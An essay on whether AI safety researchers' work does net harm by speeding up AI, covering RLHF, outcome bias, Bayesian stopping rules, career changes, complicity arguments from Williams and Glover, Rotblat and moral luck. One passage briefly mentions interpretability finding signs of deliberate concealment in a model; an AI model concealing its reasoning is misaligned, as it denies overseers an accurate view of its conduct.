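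Christiano's defence is weakest on what safety researchers did with the extra time. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but later said he had underestimated the size needed by around two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work didn't do well even on GPT-3. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his research, because he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on something that suited small models. This weakens his defence more than the $10 billion does, since it removes much of the benefit that was supposed to outweigh the harm.

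The harm from losing a few days also depends on which days are lost. Christiano pointed out that in 2018 the world was doing very little each week to reduce the risk from AI. If ChatGPT and everything after it simply happened a week earlier, the world lost only one of those weeks. The loss is greater if, as Habryka feared, ChatGPT set off a race that shortened the period after it, when governments were paying attention. Christiano told Patel that the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, but much less harmful than speeding up AI in general, because it also led the world to start preparing.

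We can apply the break-even test used for the code-checker, with its invented assumption that a year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Losing three days of preparation raises the risk by about 0.016 points, the same as for the code-checker. Losing the 4–8 weeks that Habryka's figures imply for RLHF raises it by 0.15–0.31 points. RLHF was worth it if it lowered the risk by more than the lost time raised it, but neither man estimated the reduction. Christiano told Patel only that alignment work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover significantly before it sped AI up by a year. He also conceded that alignment work can easily do net harm in the view of someone who thinks AI is bad on balance even without a takeover.

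In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen admired Christiano's honesty about this but thought he was only partly facing up to how much he had hastened dangerous systems. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) also started from the observation that alignment work has commercial as well as safety value. They suggested that governments and others acting in the public interest should target their support at alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

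Christiano didn't think further research on RLHF was automatically good either, and wanted each project to come with an argument that it addressed an important failure. One of the projects he was excited about was training AI to give more correct answers where human supervisors can't easily judge them. The newcomer's code-checker fits that description. But he warned that such work would face the same objections as RLHF, because it would also make AI more useful.

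## When evidence of harm should change what a person does

Suppose the code-checker succeeded, and a company used the published training method to build a much stronger programming model. The newcomer had hoped to make supervision safer, but she may have brought dangerous systems closer. She should change how she chooses projects if her approach made this outcome likely, but not if it was bad luck.

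### Bad results and bad decisions

A patient can die in an operation that was well worth the risk. Most people accept this in principle but find it hard to apply. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In the first of five experiments, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, ratings were on average 0.70 higher when the result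 was good.

Each student saw both versions of a case, and many repeated their earlier answer, so almost half the pairs got equal ratings. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said no, but they still gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

A student might suspect that the physician knew something more, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he took the $200, a choice people rated at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The newcomer may likewise think worse of her own choice because an agenda she turned down has done well.

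In the last experiment, which was about changing course, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate tried the mystery deck, won, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. Of the 29 students who read this, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them in future, and one became less willing. Another 29 read that the classmate made the same switch but lost both times. Three of them became more willing and 12 less. Yet the classmate who lost had the better reason to switch, since a black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, while the classmate who won had left a deck that looked promising.

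Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This gap is larger than in the original study, perhaps because nobody had an earlier answer to repeat. The replication used a single scenario, so it can't show how much the bias varies between situations. No group rated the decision without knowing the result, so we don't know whether success improves people's opinion or failure lowers it.

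Most of these participants thought the result should count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely shouldn't, and they also rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. With so few people, the size of that gap is very uncertain. We can be fairly confident that results affect how people judge decisions, but less confident about how often people break a rule they accept.

Outcome bias can also affect what people do next. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and gave them almost no information. Baron and Hershey suspected that we become smug after good luck and reproach ourselves after bad luck, but they did not test how people judge their own decisions.

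### How much one result should count

If the odds were known when a decision was made, the result doesn't show whether the decision was good. Someone who draws cards from an ordinary deck, putting each one back, learns nothing about the deck, but she would learn a little from each draw if she didn't know which cards it held. Safety research resembles the unknown deck, so a newcomer should learn something from a bad result. How much she learns depends on how likely that result was if her policy was good, compared with if it was bad.

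Suppose, with invented numbers, that her policy is to work on safety methods that companies will use, and that she is 70% confident it does more good than harm. A company then misuses her work, which she thinks was 40% likely if the policy is good and 60% likely if it is bad. In 100 cases like hers before the misuse, the policy would be good in 70, and 28 of those would lead to misuse. It would be bad in the other 30, and 18 of those would lead to misuse. Her case is one of the 46 with misuse, and the policy is good in 28 of them, so her confidence should fall to about 61%.

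If the misuse was only 10% likely under a good policy and 60% likely under a bad one, it would occur in 7 of the 70 good cases and 18 of the 30 bad ones. Her confidence should then fall to 28%, although the same thing has happened. The severity of the harm doesn't affect this calculation. A terrible accident that was equally likely under either policy would leave her confidence at 70%, though it might persuade her that accidents do more damage than she had assumed.

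Whether 61% is high enough depends on how much good or harm the policy could do. If a good outcome does 10 units of good and a bad one does 15 units of harm, as in the earlier example, the policy's expected effect is +2.5 at 70%, about +0.2 at 61%, and −8 at 28%. It breaks even at 60%. After the less informative harm, the policy is still worth following, but only barely, and almost any decent alternative would be better.

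Several weak pieces of evidence can add up. Two harms of the 40-to-60 kind would bring her confidence to 51%, and three would bring it to 41%, but only if the harms are independent. Three angry articles about the same programming model, for example, are evidence of only one event.

She should also gain confidence when nothing goes wrong. Her confidence should have risen to 78% if the 40-to-60 harm had not occurred, and to 84% if the 10-to-60 harm had not occurred. People tend to forget this because they investigate only failures. As Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. Reviewing her work on fixed dates would help the newcomer count both kinds of evidence.

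### When her own predictions fail

She has to estimate the 40% and the 60% after the harm has occurred, which makes it hard to be honest. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975, in work that Baron and Hershey describe, that people who know how a story ended think the ending was more probable than people who don't know do, even when they are asked to answer as if they didn't know. So the newcomer will probably feel that misuse was always likely. She might use that feeling to condemn herself ("anyone could have seen it coming") or to excuse the policy ("we always knew this would happen"). She can settle which is fair only by checking a prediction she wrote down beforehand.

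Failed predictions about her own plan are especially informative because the plan usually depended on them. Suppose her case for the code-checker assumed that companies would keep their human reviewers until the checker had proved reliable. She might give this a 90% chance if she understands companies well enough for her policy to be good, and a 50% chance if she doesn't. If the first customer then dismisses its reviewers within a month, that outcome was 10% likely under a good policy and 50% likely under a bad one, so her confidence that the policy is good should fall from 70% to 32%. A data theft at a company she has never dealt with might do more damage but leave her confidence almost unchanged.

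She should also trust her other estimates less, because she based them on the same assumptions about how companies behave. Christiano made this kind of mistake when he misjudged how large a model his later methods needed.

Missed deadlines are weaker evidence. If 60% of good projects and 70% of bad ones finish late, finishing late should lower her confidence that her project is good only from 70% to 67%. She also learns almost nothing from a prediction that can hardly fail, such as "companies will find our work useful".

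### Deciding beforehand what would make her stop

Before she started on the code-checker, she could have written a list like this one, again with invented numbers.

| Event in the next eighteen months | Probability if her policy is good | Probability if it is bad | Her confidence if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team finishes six months late | 60% | 70% | 67% |
| A rival sells a copy of the checker | 50% | 60% | 66% |
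| The company cuts human review before the checker passes a test on unfamiliar flaws | 10% | 40% | 37% |
| The company stops the team from publishing a failed test | 5% | 30% | 28% |

The last two events would take her well below the 60% at which the policy breaks even, so they make good stopping conditions. The first two are the most likely to upset her badly, but they don't make good stopping conditions, because she would still be about 63% confident if both happened and they were independent.

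Two or three conditions are enough if she picks ones that would be rare under a good policy and common under a bad one. Adding more makes her more likely to abandon a good policy, because each condition has some chance of being met even if the policy is good. With ten independent conditions that each have a 10% chance of being met under a good policy, she would abandon that policy about 65% of the time. The conditions also need to be specific. "The company stops us from publishing a failed test" either happens or doesn't, whereas she could change what counts as "the company becomes irresponsible" each year.

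A person's condition for stopping work on a problem can be something other than failure. For example, someone who accepts Wei Dai's argument about legible problems might decide to stop once company leaders understand the problem and refuse to deploy without a solution.

Someone with no stake in her decision should then judge whether the conditions have been met. Her manager wants her to stay, and a friend who left the company last year may want her to agree with him. The field is so small that she may need to ask someone outside it. An outsider can do this because checking a specific condition takes little expertise. For example, an accountant friend can tell whether the company published the failed test.

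Judging whether the original decision was reasonable takes more knowledge, and ideally she would ask someone who doesn't know how the project turned out. She could show that person the notes she made when she accepted the offer and ask what he would have done. If everyone she could ask already knows the result, they should at least read her reasons before judging the decision. Aiyer and colleagues report that, in a 2016 study, outcome bias was weaker when people considered the decision-maker's intentions before giving their judgment.

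She should also be careful about treating other people's disappointment as new evidence. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people predicted that a physician would be slightly less competent in future after a bad result, even though they knew that someone else had performed the operation and that the physician had no further information. One participant who thought results should count said that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". A funder who loses faith in her after the misuse may be making the same mistake.

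Regular reviews can be simple. One AI safety researcher sets aside a day a week, usually Friday, to ask whether his current work still serves its original purpose. He found that without a fixed day he spent too long on details.

### Leaving a project, an employer or the field

A stopping condition should specify what she would stop doing. If training a model against the checker leaves more hidden flaws in the programs it writes, the problem is with the project. Building the same checker at another company would not help, but she could stay where she is and work on something else, or use the checker only for inspection. If the company suppresses a failed test, the employer is at fault. She would face the same problem on another team at the same company, but the project might be worth continuing elsewhere.

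To justify leaving AI safety altogether, she would need evidence of a problem that most of its projects share. One misused method is weak evidence of such a problem. She would have stronger evidence if she found that companies had used the results of nearly every safety project she knew of to release more powerful products sooner, with little gain in safety.

One effective altruism employee quit when FTX collapsed and AI companies were starting to race. The collapse was good evidence about the movement's judgement of its donors, but much weaker evidence about whether safety research speeds up AI. The race was more direct evidence on that question, though most of the people racing were not safety researchers.

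Once she has decided what is at fault, she has to compare staying with her next best option. A job whose expected effect has fallen to +0.2 is still worth keeping if the alternative is worth nothing, but she should leave a job worth +3 if she could do 5 units of good elsewhere. She also needs to estimate what her replacement would do. If she is the only person on the team who insists on publishing failed tests, the company may get worse when she leaves. But she would also tell herself this if she didn't want to leave, so she should be able to name a failed test that the company published because she insisted.

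### Do people stay too long?

People who are thinking of leaving a job have a salary, friends and a reputation to lose, and they may give these more weight than they deserve. The economist Steven Levitt ran the best experiment on this. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) describes a website he opened in January 2013, where people who couldn't make up their minds about a major decision could let a virtual coin toss influence it. They chose a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and heads generally meant making the change within two months, while tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two. There were 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job.

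Comparing people who quit with people who stayed would be misleading, because the two groups differ in many ways. The coin avoids this problem by assigning people to heads or tails at random. On important questions, such as jobs, relationships and having children, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to report having made the change. Levitt attributes any average difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups to those extra changes. For example, if the heads group were hypothetically 0.2 points happier on average and the coin had changed what one person in ten did, those people would have gained 2 points on average.

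By this method, making an important change had no statistically significant effect on happiness after two months. After six months it raised happiness by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Quitting a job and ending a relationship both had large positive effects by then. Levitt (2021), the published version, reports that people whose coin toss came up in favor of change were also more satisfied with their decisions. If participants had been judging well, those who were almost evenly torn should have ended up about equally happy whether or not they made the change. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes.

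The participants were unusual in that they tended to be young, male and highly educated, and many already followed Levitt's work. Not everyone answered the later surveys, and reports from friends whom some participants had named at the start suggest that people who obeyed the coin were more likely to reply (about 86% against 80% at two months). Levitt estimates that this difference could account for a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on decisions. He found no strong sign that it distorted the effect on happiness, but there were too few reports from friends to check that effect directly. Levitt also assumes that the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do. This may not be quite true, because someone who hopes for heads and gets tails might be unhappy about the toss itself.

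The result gives the newcomer reason to suspect that she is exaggerating how bad leaving would be for her personally, but it isn't evidence about whether leaving would be good for anyone else. It also doesn't favour leaving AI safety in particular. The study compared change with the status quo, so for a programmer elsewhere who was torn about joining a safety team, it would favour joining. Because the benefit appeared only in the six-month survey, she shouldn't judge a move by how she feels after a few weeks.

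The study also shows that people often don't do what they intend to. Before the toss, participants estimated how likely they were to make the change. Among those who said 100%, only about 80% had made it two months later if the coin came up heads, and less than half if it came up tails. A private resolution to leave if the company suppresses a test is probably no more reliable. The newcomer would do well to tell the accountant her conditions and set a date for the accountant to ask about them.

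### The cost of starting again

A researcher who changes direction loses the use of much of what she knows, because it applies only to her current work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying on the code-checker does 4 units of good a year, while a different agenda would do 1 unit in the first year, as she learned it, and 6 a year after that. Staying would do more good over two years (8 units against 7), but moving would do more over three (13 against 12). The totals are equal at two and a half years, so someone who thinks the decisive period for AI will be over by then should stay, and someone who expects it to last ten years should move.

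The years she has already spent on the checker should count only to the extent that they make her better at what she does next. The time she would need to learn new work matters much less if the evidence suggests that her present work is harmful. If staying does 2 units of harm a year, both moving and doing nothing are better from the first year.

A researcher can often make a change of direction less disruptive by choosing work closer to what she already does. Moving from building code-checkers to testing other people's would let her keep using most of her skills, and would also address the complaint that her team had given companies a better product. The studies of students and mentors weakly support making only a moderate change.

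### A researcher who changed course

One researcher's account of four years in AI safety describes two changes of mind, both made for good reasons. The writer had been telling people to work on interpretability, but had no convincing answer when someone at a workshop in Paris asked what the point of it was. Later, the writer worked backwards from an AI catastrophe, asking what chain of events would lead to one and which link the research would break. It didn't seem to break any, so the writer moved to policy and governance.

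It was reasonable to act on this, but as the writer acknowledged, it was evidence more about the writer's own grasp of the research than about the research itself. A reader replied that interpretability might let people tell a trustworthy model from a deceptive one, and that Anthropic had already used it to find signs of deliberate concealment in a model whose written reasoning left the matter unclear. If the reader is right, other people had good reasons to stay in interpretability. Someone who can't explain how her own work would help should first spend a week or two asking colleagues who might know.

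The other change concerned evaluations, the tests that outside groups run on AI models. The writer had argued publicly that evaluations might do more harm than good, because they had never blocked or delayed a release and might only make companies look responsible. Then the European Union's AI Act gave evaluations some legal force, at least on paper, and the writer's organisation now carries them out. Because the writer had stated the fact the objection depended on, it was clear what had to change. The organisation should stop if several years pass and no regulator has held back or restricted a model because of an evaluation, since the objection will then be as strong as it was before the law.

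The writer thinks it would be suspicious never to change course, and mentions having revised the strategy a dozen times. But changing too often is also a danger, since a researcher who changes course every four months will spend most of her time learning. The writer also recommends regular attempts to disprove one's own strategy. These take less time than regular changes of course, and most of them should end with the researcher returning to her existing work.

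## Blame, regret and the claim that someone else would have done it

Even after estimating the effects of her work as well as she can, the newcomer may not know whether she did anything wrong. If a company has used her team's training method to build a dangerous model, her friends will probably tell her that the rival group would have published the method within a year anyway. If they are right, her counterfactual impact is smaller, but she might still deserve blame. Philosophers have argued about this excuse for fifty years, often using the example of a chemist called George.

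### George's job offer

George is a character in Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). He has just finished a doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will continue its work whether or not George joins. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal. The older man admits he is offering to help partly because the rival alarms him.

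A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their consequences, would tell George to accept because the research would go more slowly and his children would be better off. On this view, George is as responsible for what he knowingly allows as for what he does, so if he refuses, he is responsible for the rival's faster progress. Williams calls this "negative responsibility". He thinks it appeals to people because it extends the attractive idea of impartiality. If it doesn't matter morally who receives a benefit, perhaps it doesn't matter who produces it either.

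George could object that he would feel terrible in the job. A utilitarian (a consequentialist who counts happiness) can reply that if accepting really is best, his guilt is irrational and deserves little or no weight. Williams thinks this is the right answer for a utilitarian to give, and that it shows what is wrong with the theory. George's disgust expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant experience, and he may have built his life around such beliefs. The utilitarian asks him to set them aside because other people, whose aims he rejects, have made accepting the job the best option. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

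Williams concludes that George shouldn't take the job, but he doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. He offers no rule for deciding when integrity should prevail. Venkatesh notes in a doctoral thesis defending utilitarianism that philosophers still interpret Williams's objection in many ways.

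The stakes are probably part of the difference. Williams says that the harm in George's case is on a smaller scale, and he doesn't say how much faster the rival would work. If the rival were likely to invent a weapon that killed a million people, George's refusal would be much harder to defend. Someone who goes to work on AI because she fears a catastrophe therefore can't rely on Williams's verdict about George, since she thinks the stakes are far higher in her own case.

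### Glover on "it makes no difference"

If "someone else will do it" were always a good excuse, it would excuse almost anything. Jonathan Glover pointed out in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), that somebody is always willing to be a hired killer or to supervise a gas chamber. Yet he thinks people who judge acts by their consequences, as he does, will find the excuse very hard to refute.

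A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this helps, because "everyone" has to mean every scientist whose place an equally qualified person would take. If all of them accepted the work, the research would go on much as it would have anyway. If we leave such details out, asking the question can lead to dangerous choices. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because the others didn't.

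Glover's argument from side effects is more successful. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful research, whereas other applicants may not care whether theirs is useful. His refusal may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues who know him, and he can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to deceive his employer for years, and Glover doubts that people can easily confine that much dishonesty to one part of their lives.

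Some side effects grow by repetition, which Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. One scientist's refusal might encourage a second scientist to refuse, and then a third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that George would prevent 4 units of harm by taking the job instead of his rival. If his refusal has a 10% chance of starting a wave of refusals that prevents 50 units, refusing prevents 5 units on average and is the better choice. If the chance is 5%, refusing prevents only 2.5 units on average and he should accept. No one could know these chances precisely, and Glover says we often can't tell even roughly where a spiral would begin. Williams thought that George was too obscure to set a precedent and that other people had probably already made up their minds about such work.

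Glover agrees that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing the job. A scientist with little influence, a large family and hardly any chance of another job might do best to accept. George is nearly in this situation, and Glover thinks we should admit that the excuse works in such cases. He adds, with some irony, that it may sometimes be better not to say so in print.

He rejects the principle, taken from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that evil may come into the world so long as it doesn't come through me. Someone who follows it avoids doing evil herself while other people suffer the consequences. He also denies that we lose our integrity whenever we overrule a moral feeling. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday, and he is right to ignore the guilt. This argument doesn't work for George, because the atheist no longer believes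 that he ought to be in church, while George still believes that chemical weapons are wrong.

Glover is more persuasive when he separates judging an act from judging a person. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, we might admire the trait that stopped him and still think he made the wrong choice. We would admire him less if he said that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and was letting nineteen more people die to preserve his integrity. The newcomer can likewise think that a colleague was wrong to resign, or wrong to stay, without thinking badly of him.

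### The same argument about AI companies

Readers had much the same argument in the comments on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. One took the older chemist's side, arguing that if a safety-minded researcher turns down a job at an AI company, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it, and the company will still use its safety team for publicity. He would probably also accept a job making AI more capable, because the beliefs of people in an organisation tend to converge, so a few persuasive employees can make the whole company more careful. He added that an engineer's warning is harder to dismiss than one from the safety department, and that engineers may see developments that safety staff don't.

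Unlike George, who helps by doing his work worse than the rival would, a researcher on a safety team helps by doing hers better, so she doesn't need to deceive her employer. The case for the engineering job is weaker. The commenter accepted that a replacement would do the technical work about as well, so all the benefit has to come from influencing colleagues or exposing dangers to the public. When Ellen said he knew of no one who had yet exposed an AI company in this way, the commenter answered that people would do so once the danger was close. Someone who takes a job for this reason should at least decide beforehand what she would report.

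Ellen's main answer is close to Glover's point about side effects. Ellen said it can be limiting to consider one person's decision on its own. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community might realise that something was wrong. He would rather see the companies hire "less talented sketchy-looking people" than benefit from the reputation of well-meaning people. 80,000 Hours replied that working at such a company, even in a non-safety role, can be the best career step for some of its readers.

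Ellen's argument works better against 80,000 Hours than against the newcomer. Thousands of people see the 80,000 Hours job board, so they might notice if these jobs disappeared. If the newcomer quietly turns down one offer, almost nobody will know, and the company will hire the next person on its list. She could change that by saying publicly why she refused, though in a field this small, doing so might hurt her career later.

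### Hinton and Rotblat

Geoffrey Hinton, an early backer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That May, he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. The excuse is plausible for his later work, when companies had begun to compete for people like him, but less so for the decades when few researchers believed in neural networks, because a replacement might have taken years to appear.

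The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, before the bomb was finished. When he realised in 1939 that such a bomb might be possible, he feared that someone would build it, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur", he later wrote in a passage quoted by The Independent. He joined the project because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

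Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and they stayed. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons they gave him. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat believed most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

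Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. But Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a claim by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. They were in a dispute with the Americans over foreign scientists, and it suited the head of the British mission to remove people who weren't British. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat warned that he had left out personal matters, which he said were not unimportant. Both accounts could be true if he wanted to leave when it suited his superiors to let him go.

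A reader of Wellerstein's article noticed that Rotblat stayed for eight months after Groves's remark, which suggests that the news about Germany mattered more. Rotblat said in a 1998 interview that he had doubted from his start at Los Alamos that the Germans could finish in time, but had stayed in case they found a shortcut. So he left when his reason for joining no longer applied. He didn't need Williams's argument about integrity to justify leaving, because a consequentialist who thought the bomb was useful only against Germany would have left too.

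His departure did nothing to stop the bomb. It was also unlikely to start one of Glover's spirals, because the Los Alamos intelligence chief made him promise not to tell anyone why he was going. His colleagues heard only that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He had influence later, after he moved into medical physics and began to campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, the series of conferences he had helped to found. Yet forty years after leaving, he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

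### Moral luck

Suppose the newcomer and a friend choose similar projects, with equal care and equally good evidence. A company uses the newcomer's method to build a model that does terrible damage, while the friend's method has no effect. Many people would blame the newcomer more. Psychologists would call this outcome bias, but some philosophers doubt that it is always a mistake. Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed the question in two 1976 papers, both called "Moral Luck".

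In Nagel's example, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. He is guilty of a fairly minor offence if nobody is there, but if he kills someone, he is to blame for the death and may go to prison, though he was equally reckless either way. The newcomer and her friend weren't reckless at all, so their case is a harder test of whether results should count towards blame.

One view is that people deserve blame only for their choices, because it is unfair to blame them for what they can't control. People who hold this view can still explain why we treat the two drivers differently. An accident is often evidence of how carelessly someone drove, and the driver who kills someone is responsible for one more thing than the other driver but isn't a worse person. Nagel objected that if we set aside everything a person didn't control, there may be nothing left to blame or praise. The newcomer, for example,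 didn't choose her temperament, her teachers, or to be born at a time when people could build dangerous AI. Nagel didn't think anyone had solved this problem.

The opposite view is that results can change whether a choice was justified. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. If he becomes a great artist, he may have a justification that he couldn't have been sure of when he left. If he turns out to have no talent, he has no justification. An injury on the journey would be different, because it would make the project fail without showing that it was misconceived. But even a masterpiece seems a poor justification to offer his family. Similarly, if a researcher risks strangers' lives and gets lucky, her luck doesn't show that she was entitled to take the risk.

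Williams's most useful idea for the newcomer is agent-regret. A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. Everyone who sees the accident is sorry, but we expect the driver to feel something more, because he killed the child. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would be disturbed if he agreed at once and thought no more about it. He may want to do something for the child's family, though he doesn't deserve to be punished.

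Hinton made a similar distinction after winning the Nobel Prize in physics in October 2024. He told reporters that people can regret something they knew they shouldn't have done, or something they would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. He said his own regret was the second kind.

If the newcomer chose carefully, this is probably the right attitude for her too. She can help repair the damage, or warn others about how it happened, without deciding that her choice was wrong. Her connection to the harm is also weaker than the driver's. Williams says it is misleading to think of Jim as acting on the world through the soldier who shoots the captives, because the soldier has aims of his own. The company that used her method also made its own decisions, and deserves most of the blame if it ignored the danger.

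### Could anyone have known by 2010?

Even if a researcher can be blamed only for her choice, not its outcome, she may still be to blame for harm she didn't foresee but should have. People in AI safety disagree about whether they should have foreseen the effects of their own early warnings, which may have attracted talented people to AI who then helped speed up its development.

The disagreement came up in November 2025 in the discussion of *The problem of graceful deference*. One participant said that a main effect of Yudkowsky's community had been to draw "lots of young blood" into AI. Another agreed that this was plausible but asked who could have predicted it. He said some people might have been saying so by 2015 or 2018, but he doubted that anyone in 2006 or 2010 had given good reasons to expect that people who read a clear explanation of the danger would start trying to build the technology.

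The reply was that it was "not an impossible call", because there had been a warning in 2010. That year a user of the forum LessWrong suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped create it. Yudkowsky reacted with alarm and suppressed discussion of the idea, which became notorious as Roko's Basilisk. The participant thought this showed that treating something as frightening also makes it exciting, and that some people then take pride in handling it unharmed. He compared it to the "demon core", a piece of plutonium that killed two Los Alamos scientists in separate accidents during risky experiments.

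The Basilisk affair is weak evidence that warnings would lead people to start companies and spend billions of dollars. It showed only that forbidding an idea can make it popular on one forum. The Manhattan Project was a better precedent, and anyone could have read about it by 2010. Rotblat and many of his colleagues helped build a weapon because they were afraid somebody else would build it first. But they were in a war against a known enemy, unlike the people worrying about AI in 2006.

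Wei Dai complained that Yudkowsky's plan to build safe AI first would inspire rivals. He offered to look up his old posts on Yudkowsky's mistakes, and if they predicted a race, at least one person foresaw part of the problem. But the criticism applies much less to people who only explained why AI might be dangerous than to people who announced a plan to build it.

The participant who brought up the Basilisk admitted that he hadn't foreseen the problem, but still called it a strategic error because "reality doesn't grade on a curve". The other participant accepted that in a sense, but replied that we have to compare people with their contemporaries when we ask how good their judgement was. The same is true of blame. If nobody could reasonably have known that the warnings would backfire, the people who gave them have something to regret but did nothing blameworthy.

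They would not necessarily be to blame even if they had foreseen the risk. Suppose that in 2006 a careful person would have given a 20% chance that the warnings would mostly attract people who wanted to build AI. Speaking might still have been right, because silence would have left the world less prepared if somebody built it anyway. They could fairly be blamed for never considering the risk, or for ignoring an easy way to reduce it, such as encouraging the audience to study the danger before trying to build anything.

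Someone who starts a course on the dangers of AI today has less of an excuse than anyone had in 2006, because she can read Altman's 2015 emails to Musk. If many of her students go on to reason as he did, she can't say nobody could have foreseen it.
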